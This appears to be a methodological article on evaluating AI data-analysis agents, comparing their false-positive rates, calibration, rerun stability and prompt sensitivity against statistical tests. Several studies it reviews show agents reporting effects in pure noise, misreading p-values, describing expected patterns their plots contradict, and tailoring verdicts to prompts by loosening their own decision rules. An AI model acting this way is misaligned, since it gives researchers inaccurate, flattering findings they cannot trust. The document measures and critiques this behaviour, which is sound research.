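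To score stated confidence, the task maker can fix the list of events in advance. If the agent must give a probability for each of the 24 columns, and the Brier score averages over only those 24, extra claims don't affect the score.

### Comparing agents at equal false-positive rates

An agent that finds more planted effects than another may simply demand less evidence. Suppose two agents each analyze 100 null datasets and 100 datasets with a planted effect, and state the probability of an effect each time. A bold agent and a cautious one both report an effect when that probability is at least 50%. The maker can also apply stricter cutoffs to the bold agent's probabilities:

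| Agent and cutoff | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bold, 50% | 40% | 80% |
| Bold, 70% | 20% | 60% |
| Bold, 85% | 10% | 43% |
| Cautious, 50% | 10% | 60% |

The bold agent's raw detection rate is 20 points higher than the cautious agent's. When both agents have a false-positive rate of 10%, the bold agent's detection rate is 17 points lower, so the cautious agent is better at telling the two kinds of dataset apart. This comparison uses only the order of each agent's probabilities, so they don't need to be calibrated.

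If agents give verdicts without useful probabilities, the maker can adjust a reference test. Liu loosened the significance level of a regression test until its false-positive rate equalled the agent's, then compared detection rates. This shows whether an agent beats an equally permissive test, but the gaps in detection rate can't be used to rank agents. In the running example, a test that reports an effect whenever $d$ exceeds a cutoff detects 97% of planted effects at a false-positive rate of 40%, and 80% at a rate of 10%. The bold agent would trail the test by 17 percentage points at the 40% rate, and the cautious agent would trail it by 20 at the 10% rate, so ranking them by gap would reverse their order.

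Matching also needs many null datasets. If an agent reports 10 false positives in 100 null datasets, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 17%, and the bold agent's matched detection rate would vary from roughly 31% to 56% over that range. Liu set the test's level once on 8,000 newly simulated null datasets and once on the 80 that the agents had seen, which happened to contain unusually many misleading predictors. One agent's estimated gap changed from 3 points behind the test to 11 points ahead, though neither figure was clearly different from zero.

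Finally, a detection should require the right variable and the right sign, but Liu's count requires neither. With eight candidate predictors, an agent that ignored the data and named one at random on 40% of datasets would have a 40% detection rate under that count. Requiring the right variable would reduce its rate to 5%.

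## How often agents report effects that are not there

Current agents report effects in null datasets more often than a standard statistical test does. Liu gave the same 350 simulated return series to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, and the open model Qwen3-32B. The agents claimed that their forecasting model would beat the historical average in 16–44% of the 110 null datasets, while a regression test found a predictor in 8%.

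### Returns that nothing predicts

Each agent wrote down what it expected before opening the data. It then had 40 calls to run code and try forecasting models on the 700 months of returns. At the end, it chose one of three verdicts. Only the claim that its model would beat the historical average counts as reporting an effect. The prompt left the agents to decide how much evidence that claim needed.

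The regression test checks each of the eight candidates and the average return over the previous 12 months. Because it runs nine tests, it applies Holm's correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/9, or about 0.006, before the test reports any effect. In theory, it should report an effect in at most 5% of null datasets. It did so in 9 of the 110 (8%), and the excess could easily be due to chance.

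Even the strongest planted signal, a predictor that explains 1% of the variance over 700 months, is hard to detect. Its estimated coefficient is on average about 2.7 standard errors from zero. An analyst who already knew the right candidate and tested only that one at the 5% level would detect it roughly three-quarters of the time.

The table gives the results, with detection rates for the 80 datasets with the strongest signal. The last two columns show how often, given these rates, a claimed effect would be real if half of all datasets, or one in ten, contained a signal that strong.

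| | False-positive rate | Detection rate | Claims that are right, half with a signal | Claims that are right, one in ten with a signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 74% | 69% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 57% | 78% | 28% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 44% | 84% | 66% | 18% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% | 44% | 55% | 12% |
| Regression test | 8% | 56% | 87% | 43% |

Terra has a higher detection rate than an analyst who knows the right predictor. This is possible because Terra accepts weaker evidence, and because a detection counts even if the agent names the wrong predictor. Qwen's claims are weak evidence of an effect, since it reports one almost as often when there is no signal as when there is.

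The commercial agents' apparent advantage disappeared once Liu matched the test's false-positive rate to each agent's. When Liu set the test's level using freshly simulated null datasets, the detection rates of Opus and Sol were each 10 percentage points below the test's, and Terra's was 3 points below. When Liu used the null datasets the agents had seen, Opus was 6 points above the test, Terra 11 above and Sol 1 below. All six confidence intervals include zero, but they are 20 to 31 points wide, so a moderate advantage or disadvantage remains possible. Qwen was clearly worse than the test under both methods, by 42 and 26 points.

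The best candidate passed the uncorrected test in 51% of the 80 null datasets that had the same design as the signal datasets, but the agents reported an effect in only 16–42% of those 80. The agents must therefore have discounted some of the misleading candidates, though not enough of them.

An agent's verdict on the same dataset can also vary by chance between runs. Liu ran each agent three times on 20 of the null datasets. All three verdicts agreed on 85% of the datasets for Sol, 80% for Opus, 70% for Terra and 45% for Qwen. On 20 datasets with the strongest signal, Qwen's verdicts all agreed only 15% of the time, compared with 25% for three flips of a fair coin.

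I would not expect the exact percentages to carry over to other work. The null datasets were unusually misleading, because their best candidates passed the uncorrected test more often than the 39% rate in a much larger simulated set. The prompt set no significance level, so a rate above 5% reflects how much evidence the agents chose to require, not a broken instruction. The experiment covers one kind of task, and its straight-line effects favor the regression test. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Liu has not yet deposited the code and transcripts in a public archive. The gap between the agents and the test is better supported, because Liu specified that comparison before running the agents and all four reported effects significantly more often than the test did.

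### Demanding 5% significance

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent how much evidence to require. Liu added a sentence to the prompt telling the agent to claim to beat the average only if it would reject "no predictability" at the 5% level, taking into account every model it tried. The sentence did not say which test to use. Liu also reran Sol and Terra without the sentence, in case OpenAI had changed the models behind those names, so their starting rates differ slightly from those above.

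| | False positives without the sentence | False positives with it | Detection without it | Detection with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

With the sentence added, 100 verdicts on the null datasets changed from a claimed effect to something else, and none changed the other way. Each agent also chose the "no predictability" option less often, so the agents did not reduce false claims by giving up more.

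Opus seems to have applied the rule sensibly. It detected 45% of the strongest signals, and a regression test with the same false-positive rate detects about 39%. Sol and Terra overcorrected. Even a test with a 1% false-positive rate detects about 25% of these signals, but Sol detected only 6% and Terra 15%. One possible reason is that the sentence referred to "out-of-sample" predictability. An agent might take this to mean fitting its model on some of the 700 months and testing it on the rest, which leaves less data for the test.

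Whether the sentence helps depends on the penalty for a false claim and the share of datasets that are null. Suppose half the datasets are null and half contain the strongest signal, a correct claim earns 1 point, a false claim loses $L$ points, and every other verdict scores zero. The sentence then raises Opus's score if $L$ is above 0.9, Terra's if $L$ is above 1.4, and Sol's if $L$ is above 2.6. If nine in ten datasets are null, a penalty of 0.3 is enough for the sentence to raise all three scores.

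A researcher can also hold back some data and test the submitted model on it, rather than leave the decision to the agent. When Liu did this with the 360 hidden months, the test gave at most 5% false positives and detected 25–28% of the strongest signals for the commercial agents. That is fewer than Opus found when given the added sentence, but the false-positive rate no longer depends on how the agent interprets an instruction.

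### A sentence about earlier research

Sentences that contain no instruction can also change how often agents report an effect. Liu gave the commercial agents 160 datasets under three prompts. One included an optimistic sentence that earlier research pointed to a genuine signal, one included a skeptical sentence that predicting returns was very unlikely to work, and one included neither. Sol reported an effect in 19% of the datasets with the skeptical sentence, 38% with neither sentence and 59% with the optimistic one. The corresponding rates were 32%, 46% and 61% for Opus, and 34%, 68% and 87% for Terra. The optimistic sentence also increased the number of claims on null datasets.

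These datasets came from the earlier version of the task, in which stretches of returns repeated. Terra exploited the repeats less often after the skeptical sentence, which could exaggerate the difference between the prompts. Liu therefore recoded every such run in the way least favorable to the finding. Terra's gap between optimistic and skeptical prompts shrank from 53 to 42 percentage points, so the repeats explain only part of the gap.

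An agent may be right to respond like this. In the running example, suppose half the datasets contain an effect and an ideal analyst has to answer "effect" or "no effect". It will report an effect in 26% of the datasets if we tell it that 10% contain one, and in 74% if we tell it that 90% do. The agents' shifts are about this large, so they may have treated the sentence as reliable information about how common effects are. But a researcher may write such a sentence without meaning it as evidence, then mistake the agent's verdict for independent support for what they already believed.

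### The probabilities behind the verdicts

Liu's agents stated probabilities about how well their models would forecast the hidden months, not about whether a predictor exists. The table compares these probabilities with what happened after the agents claimed success.

| | Average stated probability | Models that beat the average | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 41% | 0.03 |
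| GPT-6.1 Sol | 69% | 48% | 0.04 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 66% | 35% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 8% | 0.21 |

All four were overconfident. This overconfidence adds at least the squared gap to the Brier score on these datasets. Terra's squared gap is nearly as large as the ideal analyst's Brier score in the running example. Liu counted runs that produced no usable model as failures, so Qwen's 8% may partly reflect broken submissions.

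Recalibration could correct the average stated probability, but the individual probabilities added little information beyond the verdict. In Liu's analysis, adding the stated probability to a prediction that already used the verdict improved its Brier score by at most 0.005, and none of the improvements was clearly different from zero. In all 3,990 runs of the commercial agents without the 5% sentence, the agent claimed success if and only if it stated a probability of at least 50%. A researcher could keep only the claims with stated probabilities above 75%, but there is little reason to expect those claims to be more reliable than the rest.

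However, this is a harsh test of the probabilities, because the outcome over 360 months is noisy even when the predictor is real. Liu didn't ask for the probability that a predictor exists. Scoring that against the planted value might have been more informative.

### Asking the agent for a finding

Many researchers give an agent a file and ask what is interesting in it, rather than asking a question that can be answered "no". Kucharski tried this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in *The era of the statisticAIn?*. The file contained 11 characteristics, all random noise, for 100 simulated people. The agent reported that more educated people had fewer leisure activities, with a p-value of 0.019, and graphed the trend. When Kucharski asked whether the analysis was robust given the number of comparisons, the agent counted about 25 tests, corrected for them and withdrew the finding.

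The withdrawal is less reassuring because Kucharski named the problem in the question. An agent that retracts whenever someone objects would also retract true findings, so we would need to raise the same objection on datasets with planted effects to learn whether the agent can distinguish true findings from false ones.

In a fresh session on the same file, the agent claimed that women had twice as many leisure activities as men, with a p-value of 0.0001. That result would survive a correction for up to 500 tests, but in the first session the agent had concluded that nothing in the dataset would survive a correction for 25. Either the noise contained a rare coincidence or the agent miscalculated the p-value. The agent also offered explanations, such as that women may count more activities as leisure.

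Gunsilius and colleagues measured the same problem on a larger scale. They simulated trials of an employment program with 2,000 participants, half of them randomly assigned to the program. Each dataset contained nine outcomes, such as earnings and psychological distress, each measured after 6 and 12 months, and the program affected none of them. They told agents that a team needed one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate its next study. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a p-value of 0.05 or less on 54% of the datasets, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 74%, GPT-6.1 Sol on 88% and GPT-6 Luna on 98%.

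The chance of at least one false finding in $k$ independent tests at the 5% level is $1-0.95^k$. By this formula, Opus's 54% is equivalent to about 15 tests, Sol's 88% to about 41 and Luna's 98% to about 76. An agent can easily run that many tests when it has 18 outcomes to choose from and can pick subgroups and control variables. Rewolinski and colleagues likewise trace most of the false "Yes" answers on their shuffled datasets to agents that tried several models and trusted the most significant one, or that misread p-values.

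Sol had the lowest false-positive rate of Liu's four agents, 16%, yet it reported a significant result on 88% of these null trials. Opus's rate rose only from 34% to 54%, which made it the more cautious of the two here. The studies' rates aren't quite comparable, because Liu's agents could answer that there was nothing to find, while the employment prompt presupposes a finding, and a report counts here even if it warns that the result is exploratory. Still, a low false-positive rate on one task doesn't mean that an agent will be careful on another.

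Agents might behave differently on simulated data than on real data, so Gunsilius and colleagues also used data from three published economics studies. They shuffled who had received the treatment in two of the studies and added an imaginary treatment to the third. Luna reported a significant result on 97% of the resulting 102 null datasets.

Gunsilius and colleagues then made the program raise employment after 12 months by 6.2 percentage points. Luna reported a significant result on every dataset, compared with 98% of datasets when there was no effect, so its p-value was almost useless for telling whether the program worked. On 12 of the 99 datasets, it picked an outcome that the program didn't affect. The agent's code was sound, though. When they ran the same analyses on new datasets, they found a significant result 68% of the time with the effect and 4–6% of the time without it. The false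 positives came from choosing the analysis and testing it on the same data.

When there is no new data, Gunsilius and colleagues propose replaying the agent. They draw many small subsamples of the original data, run the agent's chosen analysis on each, and check whether the p-value is at least as small as the one the agent reported. They then rerun the agent from scratch on these subsamples and record how often it picks the same analysis. They divide its rate of picking that analysis when the p-value is that small by its overall rate, and multiply the reported p-value by the result. Luna's median multiplier on the null trials was 19, which would turn a p-value of 0.01 into 0.19.

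This correction reduced Luna's false positive rate from 98% to 5%. It detected the 6.2-point effect in about half of the datasets, whereas a test planned in advance would have detected it in 79%. It also required 640 further runs of the agent for each null dataset. On 19 of the 99 null datasets, none of those runs repeated the original analysis, so the correction could not be estimated.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave survey data on immigration and support for the welfare state to agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They assigned some agents a belief that immigration weakens that support and others the opposite belief. Each agent fitted 100 models and chose one to report. The two groups tended towards opposite conclusions. They still did so after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real relationship, although the gap between the groups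 was less than half as large.

Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the experiment on the unshuffled data. They found the same split with Sonnet 4.6, but with Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna no agent reported a significant result in the direction of its assigned belief. Luna also found something significant in 98% of the null trials, so an agent that resists an assigned belief can evidently still report false effects when asked for a compelling finding.

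### Effects the agent expects to see

An agent can also report an absent effect without searching for one, by describing the relationship it expects instead of the one in the data. Couch and Altman (2025) tested this in *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see* with a benchmark called bluffbench. In one task, they secretly reversed the horsepower column of a well-known car dataset, so that more powerful cars appeared to use less fuel, and asked models to plot the data and describe the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all described the familiar pattern, in which fuel efficiency falls as horsepower rises, although their plots showed the opposite.

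Another task used invented data on 75 students. Study hours and exam scores had essentially no correlation, apart from a cluster of very high scores at 20–25 hours a week. Sonnet 4.5 identified the cluster but still wrote that more study was associated with slightly better scores.

Much of the error came from the column names. Posit (2026), the software company that develops bluffbench, reports that these three models described 67–85% of plots correctly when the columns had neutral names, 50–65% when the names suggested a relationship that the data contradicted, and about 10% or less on the altered famous datasets. Letting a model think for longer or write notes to itself barely helped on the altered datasets. *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere* (Altman and Couch, January 2026) reported that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 still mostly failed on such data.

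Newer models have largely overcome this. According to Posit, the best score on the altered datasets rose from 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, to 67% for Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026 and 73% for Claude Fable 5 in June. Nearly all of Fable 5's failures occurred when a safety filter had passed the question to an older model. Posit later tried the same kind of trick in longer, more realistic sessions with new material, and it no longer fooled current models. This makes it less likely that some of the improvement came from models seeing the published benchmark during training.

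The predictors given to Liu's agents had no meaningful names, so the names could not lead the agents to report an effect that was not there. A task maker can test for this mistake by generating a null dataset and naming the columns "study hours" and "exam score". If an agent reports an effect more often with these names than with neutral ones, its expectations are responsible for the difference.

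Current models still miss subtler problems in a plot. In July 2026 Posit introduced bluffbench2, in which an agent works through an ordinary analysis and draws a plot with a small flaw, such as readings from a stuck sensor or a few missing values filled in along a straight line. The best models, Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 16%. Models consistently mentioned the flaws when Posit made them a little more obvious, so Posit thinks the models can't detect the faint ones, rather than detecting them and leaving them out. Models were also less likely to notice a flaw when they had added a fitted line to the plot without being asked. Values filled in along a line make a relationship look stronger than the real measurements support, so an agent that misses them may report an effect they helped create.

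## Whether stated confidence tracks the stability of a conclusion

Researchers can check whether an agent's conclusion is stable by running the agent again, even on real data where the truth is unknown, but an agent can be consistent and wrong. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code use survey data from many countries to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. In 18 of 20 independent runs, it concluded that the data did not support the hypothesis. They then told it to select the results that best fit the hypothesis, and in 18 of 20 new runs it concluded that the data did support it. The agent was equally consistent under both prompts, but at least one of the two conclusions must be wrong.

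The stability of a conclusion is the probability that a rerun on the same data would reach it again. Stability limits how accurate an agent can be. Suppose 60% of runs on a dataset answer "effect" and 40% answer "no effect". Then either 60% or 40% of the runs are right, and an agent that states 90% confidence in every run is overconfident in either case.

### The two sanity checks

Rewolinski and colleagues repeatedly ran an agent on real and shuffled data to catch both unstable conclusions and consistent errors. They gave GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding model that newer ones have since replaced, the 11 BLADE datasets with yes-or-no questions. The agent analysed each real dataset 100 times and column-shuffled copies of it another 100 times, each time scoring its answer from 0 ("No") to 100 ("Yes").

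In each run, Rewolinski and colleagues also made one of five changes that should not affect a competent analyst: they added irrelevant columns, replaced the column names with generic ones, swapped names between columns, or opened the question with a strong belief that the answer was yes or that it was no. Swapping names is questionable because it could easily mislead a person too. However, the type of change explained only about 2.5% of the variance in scores, so most of the spread was among runs that had received the same type of change.

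The first check, the Yes check, tests whether the agent's average score on the real data is above 50. A program draws 100 scores at random with replacement from the 100 real-data scores and averages them. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the p-value is the share of averages at or below 50. The dataset passes if the p-value is below 0.05.

The second, the Overlap check, compares the scores on real data with those on shuffled data. The program draws a smooth curve through each set of scores, with an area of 1 under each curve, and measures the area under both. An overlap of 0 means the agent never confuses the two, and 1 means it responds to them identically. The dataset passes if the overlap is below 0.2.

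| Question | Average on real data (standard deviation) | Average on shuffled data | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking instructors get better ratings? | 70 (4) | 7 | 0.00 | Both |
| Do humans lose more teeth than other primates? | 94 (7) | 27 | 0.02 | Both |
| Do darker-skinned soccer players get more red cards? | 64 (10) | 23 | 0.05 | Both |
| Do age, sex and help affect how well chimpanzees crack nuts? | 70 (7) | 30 | 0.07 | Both |
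| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 53 (16) | 30 | 0.10 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher perform better? | 56 (20) | 17 | 0.28 | Yes only |
| Do group size and location affect contests between monkey groups? | 30 (5) | 25 | 0.54 | Neither |
| Do people take fewer precautions against hurricanes with feminine names? | 28 (9) | 21 | 0.55 | Neither |
| Does a simplified page layout help people with dyslexia read faster? | 21 (10) | 25 | 0.68 | Neither |
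| Do people with children have fewer affairs? | 21 (15) | 30 | 0.75 | Neither |
| Do children copy others differently across cultures and ages? | 34 (17) | 32 | 0.84 | Neither |

At least one run answered "yes" on each of the 11 datasets, but six of the datasets failed at least one check. On five of those six, the agent's average answer was "no", so the checks rejected a conclusion that most runs had not reached. The monkey scores average 30 with a standard deviation of 5, so at most about five of the 100 runs can have scored above 50. The main danger is that a researcher will run the agent until it answers "yes" and report only that run.

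The school dataset is the only one where the average answer was "yes" and the Overlap check failed. Rewolinski and colleagues take this pattern to mean that the positive conclusion may not be grounded in the data. But the averages of 56 and 17 show that the agent responded to the real data. The overlap seems to come from runs that disagreed widely about how to interpret that data.

The p-value in the Yes check is also easy to misread. It measures how certain we are about the agent's average answer, and that certainty grows with every rerun even though the dataset stays the same. With enough runs, an agent whose average answer is 51 will pass. The mortgage dataset passed with a p-value of 0.023, but with the same average and spread over only 25 runs, the p-value would have been about 0.15.

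### Adding a known signal

To check the method against a known truth, Rewolinski and colleagues simulated three versions of every dataset, with a signal that explained 0, 1 or 10% of the variance, and ran the agent 25 times on each version. With no signal, every dataset failed both checks. As the signal grew, scores generally rose and overlapped less with the scores on shuffled data. The scores for the affairs and reading questions correctly fell instead, because the signal in those datasets ran opposite to the direction the question asked about.

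Some simulated datasets passed the Overlap check but failed the Yes check because the agent's scores responded to the signal but their average did not reach "yes". A maker who kept only the verdicts would lose this information.

A 1% signal raised the agent's average answer above 50 on the soccer and mortgage datasets, probably because those datasets are large enough for a weak relationship to be significant. When Rewolinski and colleagues used the 1% version instead of shuffled data as the baseline, neither dataset still passed both checks. With this baseline, the procedure tests whether an effect is large enough to matter, and the user chooses the cutoff.

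### Strong "yes" answers on noise

Transcripts from the shuffled datasets show that an agent can answer "yes" because it misreads p-values or because it trusts the most significant model. On a shuffled copy of the affairs data, 25.7% of people without children and 24.7% of people with children had had an affair. The agent's two tests gave p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, but it wrote that the data provided evidence that people with children have fewer affairs, and scored its answer 80.

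On shuffled chimpanzee data, the agent found a significant effect of sex in one model (p = 0.012), but not of age or help. A second model showed no significant effects. The agent answered with a "weak yes" and a score of 60. The question covers three factors, which makes a false positive more likely. With three independent tests at the 5% level, at least one is significant by chance 14% of the time.

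These two failures probably affect stability differently. Most reruns might not repeat a misread p-value, but a habit of trusting the lowest p-value can produce the same false answer in run after run, especially if the agent always tries the same few models.

### Predicting the reruns

If an agent could predict how stable its own conclusions are, reruns would not be needed to measure this. Rewolinski and colleagues tested this ability with a second agent, based on the same model, which read each finished analysis and its code but ran nothing. It predicted how many of 100 repetitions, with slightly different but reasonable decisions, would score higher than the analysis it had read. They compared the prediction with the share of other runs that actually scored higher.

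The rank correlation between predictions and results was 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data. Most predictions lay between 30 and 70. Rewolinski and colleagues conclude that the agent hedges instead of giving calibrated estimates.

However, the bunching may not be a fault. A randomly chosen run is equally likely to have any rank among its peers, so the correct answers are spread evenly from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of about 29. A reviewer with no information should therefore always answer 50. A reviewer whose answers have a correlation $\rho$ with the results minimises its squared error when its answers have a standard deviation of about $29\rho$, which is 10 on real data and 5 on shuffled data. Nearly all of a well-calibrated reviewer's answers would then lie between 30 and 70 on real data, and between 40 and 60 on shuffled data.

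The predictions look uninformative rather than overconfident, though they may have varied slightly too much on shuffled data. A correlation of 0.34 means they explained about 12% of the variation in ranks, and 0.18 means about 3%. Recalibration can't fix this because the problem is poor discrimination.

The question was also a poor test of whether the agent can predict how stable its verdict is. Suppose every run on a dataset scores between 92 and 96. The conclusion is stable, but the right prediction for a typical run is still 50, because half of the other runs score slightly higher. It would be more useful to ask how many repetitions would score above 50. The study also leaves open whether an agent can judge if its conclusion is true. Testing that requires a planted answer rather than more reruns.

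### How instructions move the conclusion

Reruns under one prompt measure stability only for that prompt. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) systematically varied the prompt in nearly 5,000 runs with four models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3. Each agent tested a fixed hypothesis on one of three datasets and had to estimate a fixed quantity, such as the difference in the probability of a red card between dark-skinned and light-skinned players. The quantity was fixed because analysts who estimate different quantities can disagree without either being wrong.

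One of the five prompts was neutral, one described the hypothesis as plausible, and one described it as implausible. The fourth was a request to look for supporting analyses within conventional practice, and the fifth openly encouraged p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one is significant. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher under the p-hacking prompt than under the "implausible" prompt, by 34 percentage points on a question about television news and political views and by 66 points on a question about whether AI assistance slows programmers down. The share differed modestly between the "plausible" and "implausible" prompts.

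A second agent audited every run for invalid methods and invented results. It rejected about 22% of runs under the first three prompts, 53% under the fourth and 57% under the p-hacking prompt. Removing those runs narrowed the gap between prompts but did not close it, so some of the steering came from analyses the auditor considered sound. Someone reading any one of those analyses could not tell that the prompt had asked for support.

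Alizadeh and colleagues found that telling Claude Code to select supportive results changed its verdicts much more than its estimates. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, fitted about 53 models per run, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.5, fitted about 18. Under the instruction, the share of Claude Code's estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose only from 19% to 26%, well within the uncertainty, while its supportive verdicts rose from 2 to 18 out of 20. Codex barely changed on either measure, with supportive verdicts rising from 3 to 5. An evaluator who looked only at Claude Code's estimates would conclude that the instruction had almost no effect.

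The paper attributes the change to missing decision rules. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans stated what would count as support, for example that at least four of six estimates must be negative and significant. Under the other prompt, 8 did. But the paper's counts suggest that missing rules explain only a small part of the change, because verdicts also changed among runs with a rule. Under the neutral prompt, two runs supported the hypothesis, and neither was among the 11 with a rule. Under the other prompt, 18 runs supported it and only 12 runs had no rule, so at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule supported it.

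A written rule evidently didn't restrain the agent. Only 2 of the 20 conclusions quoted the rule from the plan, down from 10 under the neutral prompt. In a few runs the agent loosened the standard, in one case calling a p-value of 0.10 supportive. A developer who wants the rule enforced should have a separate program apply it to the agent's estimates.

Both experiments partly measure obedience. An agent told to select supportive results and then report a verdict may have understood "support" as the verdict it was asked to produce. Merely stating a researcher's belief had much less effect. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy, supportive verdicts rose from 2 to 5 with Claude Code and from 3 to 4 with Codex, which could easily be chance, and the average estimates hardly changed. The opening statements of belief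 in the BLADE experiment also had little effect.

This seems to conflict with Liu's experiment, where one sentence about earlier research greatly changed how often agents reported an effect. A likely reason is that Liu's sentence described evidence from other studies, which is relevant to whether an effect exists, while a researcher's belief is not. Liu's signals were also weak, so agents had more reason to rely on what they were told. The models also differed, and no study has compared the two kinds of sentence on the same datasets.

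A working paper by Asher and co-authors, *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, examines the same risk. Bertran and colleagues cite it as evidence that models can tailor their conclusions to what the researcher seems to prefer.

### Human analysts disagree too

Human analysts also reach different conclusions from the same data. In the original red-card study, 29 teams of researchers analysed one dataset, and 20 found significant evidence of bias. Rewolinski and colleagues had three data scientists score the 29 reports on the agent's scale. Of these reports, 76% scored above 50, compared with 86% of the agent's runs. The scores for the human reports were spread fairly evenly, while the agent's clustered around 70 and 40. The agent's runs may disagree simply because the question is ambiguous.

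The immigration study offers a similar comparison with 73 human teams. Most estimates from people and from both agents had confidence intervals that included zero, and only 8 of 72 human teams concluded that the data supported the hypothesis. People's beliefs seem to have affected their estimates more than their verdicts. Teams that opposed immigration produced slightly more negative estimates than neutral teams, an average of −0.013 against −0.001 standard deviations, but found support for the hypothesis equally often. In contrast, the instruction to find support mostly changed Claude Code's verdict. Nobody gave the human teams such an instruction, so we can't tell whether they would have resisted it.

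### What reruns are worth

Whether the spread across runs is a better signal than stated confidence depends on why runs differ. The running example can show this. Suppose each run's small decisions about cleaning and modelling shift its estimate away from the plain difference $d$ by a random amount, with standard deviation $s$, and the run reports an effect if its estimate exceeds 0.15. The share of runs that report an effect is then

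$$\Phi\left(\frac{d-0.15}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At $d = 0.28$, this share is 99.5% if $s$ is 0.05, and 67% if $s$ is 0.3, but the ideal analyst's probability is 88% in both cases. The share matches that probability closely only if $s$ happens to be about 0.11. The spread measures how much the agent's decisions matter, which has no necessary connection with how much noise the sample contains.

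It can still be useful. With $s = 0.05$, treating the share as a probability of an effect gives these Brier scores:

| Confidence signal | Runs per dataset | Brier |
|---|---|---|
| One run's verdict, treated as certain | 1 | 0.159 |
| Share of runs reporting an effect | 5 | 0.122 |
| Share of runs reporting an effect | 20 | 0.115 |
| Share of runs reporting an effect | Unlimited | 0.113 |
| One run's probability, if it is as accurate as its estimate allows | 1 | 0.112 |
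| Ideal analyst | – | 0.103 |

Counting verdicts across five runs gives most of the improvement available from reruns. But one run that states a well-calibrated probability does as well as any number of votes, because a vote discards how far the estimate was from the cutoff. Counting verdicts therefore mainly helps agents whose stated confidence is poor. In Liu's return-forecast study, the stated probabilities added little beyond the verdict, so reruns might well have helped there. Scoring stated confidence and verdict counts against the planted values on the same datasets would test this directly.

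On the BLADE data, the checks usually settled on a result within 5 to 10 runs for 8 of the 11 datasets. The soccer dataset took about 15 runs, the school dataset gave the wrong classification more than half the time until about 50, and the mortgage dataset needed nearly all 100. So a researcher needs the most runs on the datasets where rerunning matters most. Very few runs can also mislead. If two or three runs all happen to score above 50, the Yes check reports a p-value of about 0.0001, because every average it draws is above 50 too. Rewolinski and colleagues used 200 runs per dataset and concede that needing so many may discourage casual use. They suggest rules for stopping early, which would let a researcher do more runs only where the first few disagree.

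It is also unclear what population a share of runs describes. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026) warns that much nuance could be lost when researchers decide what to conclude from many reanalyses. The mix of prompts and models affects the result, and some analyses are counted more than once. In the immigration study, the largest group of identical statistical models contained 18 from Claude Code and 17 from Codex, but 3 from human teams. The agents had mostly repeated checks on one preferred model. Counting each check as separate evidence would make that model's result look better supported than it is.

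The votes fail when the runs share a bias. Suppose every run chooses a flattering analysis that raises its estimate by 0.2, and the observed difference is 0.05. With $s = 0.05$, 98% of runs report an effect, although the ideal analyst's probability is 18%. More reruns would repeat the error. Running the agent on shuffled copies of the data would expose the bias, because the agent would report an effect on about 63% of them.

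## Effect-size intervals and effects the data cannot identify

An agent can be 99% sure that an effect exists without knowing whether it is worth acting on. An interval for the effect's size can distinguish between cases with the same stated probability. Most readers can ignore a difference between groups A and B that is probably between 0.01 and 0.03, but if it is probably between 0.1 and 0.9, they will want to act on it or collect more data.

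### Coverage and the interval score

Coverage is the share of stated intervals that contain the true value. An agent that states 95% intervals should have coverage of about 95% over many datasets.

Coverage alone is easy to game. An agent that always answers "between −1,000 and 1,000" has 100% coverage. If 100% looks suspicious, the agent can give this answer on 95% of datasets and "exactly 5,000" on the rest, which achieves 95% coverage without reading any data.

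The interval score prevents this by charging for width as well as for misses. *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling* (2026) credits it to Winkler (1972). If the agent states an interval from $L$ to $U$ at level $1-\alpha$, its score is

$$(U-L) + \frac{2}{\alpha} \times (\text{distance from the interval to the true value})$$

The distance is zero when the interval contains the true value, and lower scores are better. For a 95% interval, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and the multiplier $2/\alpha$ is 40.

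With this multiplier, an agent gets its best expected score by reporting its honest interval. Suppose the agent lowers $L$ by a tiny amount. The width always rises by that amount, and the penalty falls by 40 times that amount if the true value lies below $L$. Lowering $L$ therefore improves the expected score as long as the agent thinks the true value has more than a 1 in 40 (2.5%) chance of being below it. The same holds for raising $U$, so the best interval leaves out 2.5% of the agent's probability at each end.

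In the running example, an observed difference of 0.28 gives a 95% interval from 0.003 to 0.557. The table compares this interval's score with the scores of a narrower and a wider interval.

| Stated interval | True effect 0.3 | True effect 0.55 | True effect 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 to 0.557 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 0.20 to 0.36 | 0.16 | 7.76 | 8.16 |
| −1 to 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

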